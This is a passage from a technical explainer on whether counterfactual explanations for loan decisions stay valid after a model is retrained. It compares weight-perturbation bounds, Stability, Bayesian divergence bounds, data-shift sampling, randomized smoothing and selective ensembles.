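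A larger box is less reassuring than it sounds, because random weight changes tend to cancel out. Suppose a linear model has 100 features, all equal to 1 for this applicant, and each weight moves randomly and independently, by between −r and r. The standard deviation of the change in her score is r × √(100/3), or about 5.8r. If the counterfactual's score is 25r above the threshold, it has about a 99 percent chance of passing all 1,378 draws. But if retraining lowers every weight by r/3, which is well inside the box, her score falls by 33r and the bank refuses her.

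Retraining on new records can easily produce such coordinated changes, because the same data affect many weights at once. This may help explain why APΔS did badly in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison when they retrained from new starting weights. Sampling changes saves the bank from training more models, but it will probably never make changes of the kind it samples.

### Models that agree on real applicants

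Hamman and colleagues also reject the distance between weights as a measure of change. In an extreme example from Marzari and colleagues' preprint, a model gives a score of 0.5 to every input up to a threshold θ, which is at least as high as any input in the data. Raising θ by any amount leaves every score on the data unchanged.

Hamman and colleagues instead define a "naturally-occurring" change by how the new model's scores behave:

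- At every input, the new model's score equals the base model's score on average.
- The new model's score never changes faster than γ per unit of distance between inputs.
- The score varies little from one possible new model to another at realistic inputs.

They then measure how safe a counterfactual x is by its Stability, S. The bank draws n points around x from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. At each point it takes the base model's score and subtracts γ times the distance from x. S is the average of the results, so it is high when the base model gives high scores all around x.

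Their theorem bounds the chance that the new score falls more than a margin t below S. If γ₀ is the corresponding limit on how fast the base model's score changes, then

P(new score at x ≥ S − t) ≥ 1 − exp(−n t² / (8(γ + γ₀)²σ²)).

The counterfactual stays valid if the new score is at least 0.5, so the bank wants S − t to be at least 0.5.

The proof first shows that the new model's score at x is at least the average of its scores at the sampled points, minus the same distance terms, because the score can't change faster than γ. This average differs from S only through the average gap between the two models' scores at those points. The proof then relies on the average gap usually being close to its expected value when there are many normally distributed points. This step also requires the expected gap to be less than t/2 for the model actually drawn.

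The guarantee's strength comes mostly from this extra condition. Suppose γ = γ₀ = 1 and σ = t = 0.1. With 100 points, the bound is 95.6 percent, and with 1,000 points it is almost exactly 100 percent. But these points are all inputs scored by the base model. Drawing more of them describes the neighbourhood more precisely but adds no information about the replacement model. If the condition fails for that model, the bound doesn't apply, however many points the bank draws. The formula therefore doesn't estimate p, because the bank still has to know how often the condition holds.

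The first assumption can also fail. Counterfactual A in the opening example scored 0.95 under the base model and averaged 0.61 under the retrained ones. Marzari and colleagues tested the assumption on networks with random weight changes, using ten counterfactuals from each of three datasets. They rejected equality for 50 to 100 percent of the counterfactuals, depending on the dataset and the size of the changes. With 1,000 or 10,000 networks per test, even a trivial difference leads to rejection. The average difference in score was only 0.008 in the mildest case, but with larger weight changes it reached 0.207, which is enough to reverse many decisions. However, they did not retrain these networks, so the test doesn't show how well the assumption describes ordinary retraining.

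The bank rarely knows γ, so Hamman and colleagues propose a version that replaces γ times the distance with the observed difference between the base model's scores at x and at the sampled point. This version is easy to compute and can still be a good heuristic, but the first step of the proof no longer holds. RobX, the most robust method in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, uses a similar score without such a theorem.

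### How far a Bayesian model moves

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each one. It makes predictions by averaging the scores of networks drawn from that distribution, and new data change the distribution. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, bound the effect of such an update on a counterfactual. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Their first theorem is

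new average score ≥ old average score − 2√(D/2).

A second theorem shows that the variance of the scores can rise by at most 6√(D/2). The search method, PSCE, looks for counterfactuals whose scores have a high average and a low variance to begin with.

The first bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, under which the probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). The same maximum applies to the difference in an average of scores between 0 and 1, so the bound's extra factor of 2 is unnecessary. Duell and Fan calculate that a counterfactual with an average score of 0.95 stays above 0.5 if D is at most 0.101. Without the extra factor, the limit on D is 2 × 0.45² = 0.405, four times as high. The same correction halves the 6 in the second theorem.

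Even the corrected bound covers only small updates. Duell and Fan tested it by training a model on 95 percent of a breast cancer dataset, then adding 1 percent at a time and updating only the last layer at a very low learning rate. In all five updates, the estimated D was below 0.0005 and the bound held. In the first, the average score rose from 0.9977 to 0.9981, while the bound was a minimum of 0.9720.

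The theorem's bound can be too loose to be useful after full retraining, because divergence adds up over the weights. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights with independent normal distributions, and an update shifts each one's mean by a tenth of its standard deviation. Then D = 1,000 × 0.1²/2 = 5 and √(D/2) = 1.58. No score can fall by more than 1, so a bound of 1.58 provides no guarantee for this update.

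The bank also can't compute D until it has the new model, and by then it could just run that model on the counterfactual. The bound is more useful for making a commitment. A bank could promise not to adopt any update with D above 0.4 while its advice is outstanding, and it would then know that every counterfactual with an average score of 0.95 remains valid.

An average score can also give a lower bound on p. If each refusing network has a score below 0.5, and a share q of networks refuse, the average score must be below 1 − q/2. An average of at least 0.95 therefore means that q is below 0.1, so p is above 0.9. But a high p doesn't guarantee a high average score. Counterfactual B had an average score of only 0.59, although 95 percent of the retrained models approved it.

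### Shifts in the data

Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in the NeurIPS workshop paper *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts*, estimate the probability that a counterfactual remains valid when the training data changes. They use a linear approximation and sample shifts from the set of all datasets within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original. This distance is roughly how far records have to move, on average, to turn one dataset into the other.

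Limiting the distance between old and new data addresses the weakness of bootstrap samples, which contain only old records. For example, if a recession cuts every applicant's income by £500, the new data are £500 from the old, and a bank can include this shift by setting the limit at £500 or more. Zhao and colleagues point out that experts in a field can judge a plausible data shift more easily than a plausible change in a model's weights. They report higher validity and smaller changes for the applicant than with methods that bound the weights.

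The estimate applies to the sampled shifts, and the linear approximation is most reliable when these are small. A shift's distance from the original data doesn't determine how the decision boundary changes. A £500 cut for everyone and a £5,000 cut for one applicant in ten are equally distant, but the second may change far more decisions near the threshold. The bank therefore has to decide which shifts within the limit are likely, just as it has to weight the models in an admissible space.

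| Method | What may change | What it promises | What the bank computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaRCE | Anything the bank can retrain and sample | With credibility α, p exceeds δ | k trained models |
| RNCE | Every weight, by up to r | Every allowed model agrees | An exact optimisation for each candidate |
| APΔS | Every weight, by a random amount up to r | With the chosen confidence, at least a share δ agree | Over a thousand altered copies, no training |
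| Stability | Anything that meets the assumptions about scores | The new score is very probably above S − t | Base-model scores at nearby points |
| PSCE | The distribution over weights, by a divergence D | The average score falls by no more than a known amount | A Bayesian network and, after the update, D |
| Wasserstein sampling | The training data, within a chosen distance | An estimated probability of staying valid | Many sampled data shifts |

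A bank could combine these methods by using APΔS or Stability to discard fragile candidates during the search, then checking the chosen point on freshly trained models as before.

### The same count for ordinary decisions

The technique of counting agreements and putting a lower bound on the true share was in use before it was applied to counterfactuals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used it to protect image classifiers from small, deliberate changes to an image. The method adds random normal noise to many copies of the image, classifies each one, and returns the most common class.

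It first uses 100 noisy copies to guess that class. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, L, for the share that agree, with 99.9 percent confidence. Using separate copies prevents the guess from biasing the count, for the same reason that a searched counterfactual needs fresh models. If L is above 0.5, no change to the image smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(L)

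can alter the most common class, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and 99,000 copies agree, L is about 0.989 and the protected distance is about 1.1.

This last step turns a count of random results into a guarantee about every small change to the image, including the worst one. It works because the noise distributions around two nearby images overlap heavily, so the share of noisy copies whose classifications agree can't drop suddenly between them. BetaRCE has no equivalent step because retrained models aren't distributed around the base model in such a regular way.

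Later work kept the certificate and improved the classifier. Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images against changes of up to 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using a generative model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) apply the same kind of vote to retrained models in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They train several models that differ in their random starting conditions and take their vote on each case. A binomial test then checks whether the leading class has a majority among all the models that such training could produce. If the evidence is too weak, the ensemble abstains.

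With 32 models, two classes and a 5 percent test, the ensemble returns a class only if it gets at least 23 votes. It then returns the class that fewer models would predict at most 5 percent of the time, so two separately trained ensembles give opposite answers in at most 10 percent of cases. Black and her co-authors found no contradictory answers on several benchmark datasets, with abstention rates as low as 1.5 percent.

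The vote needs far less agreement than a certificate for 0.9, which takes all 32 models, because it only has to show that p is above 0.5. This is enough because the bank would decide with the whole ensemble instead of one model drawn from it. An applicant with p = 0.8 has a one in five chance of refusal from a single new model, but a new ensemble of 32 would almost never refuse her. However, the bank has to run 32 models for every application and find another way to decide cases where the ensemble abstains.

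Lockfisch and colleagues later applied this approach to medicine. They measured disagreement among networks for medical images and found that small ensembles with an option to abstain removed most of the measurable inconsistency.

### When retraining is too expensive

A bank can also make decisions with a large language model by writing each applicant's record as text and fine-tuning the model (training it further) on past cases. Two fine-tuned versions can be equally accurate and still disagree about an applicant. Training dozens of copies to measure this disagreement is often impractical.

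*Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman et al., 2024; published at ICML 2025) tests the one model the bank already has instead of using the copies. A language model represents each record as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The test samples points near the applicant's embedding and scores them with that model. The measure is high if these scores are high and close to the applicant's own score. This is essentially the practical version of Stability, applied to the applicant's embedding instead of her features.

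As with Stability, the accompanying theorem gives a probabilistic guarantee for fine-tuned models that meet certain assumptions. The sampled points are again variations of the input, and most don't match any record that an applicant could submit. The test needs no training, although an accurate result may require many sampled points. The paper's experiments compared measures by their running time and by how well they correlated with disagreement among models that the researchers had fine-tuned. The test balanced the two better than existing measures did.

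The bank can use a correlation to rank applicants by risk, but not to convert a value of the measure into a value of p. It still needs some fine-tuned copies for that. If it has only five and they all agree, the lower credible bound under the Jeffreys prior is about 0.69, and the Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.55.
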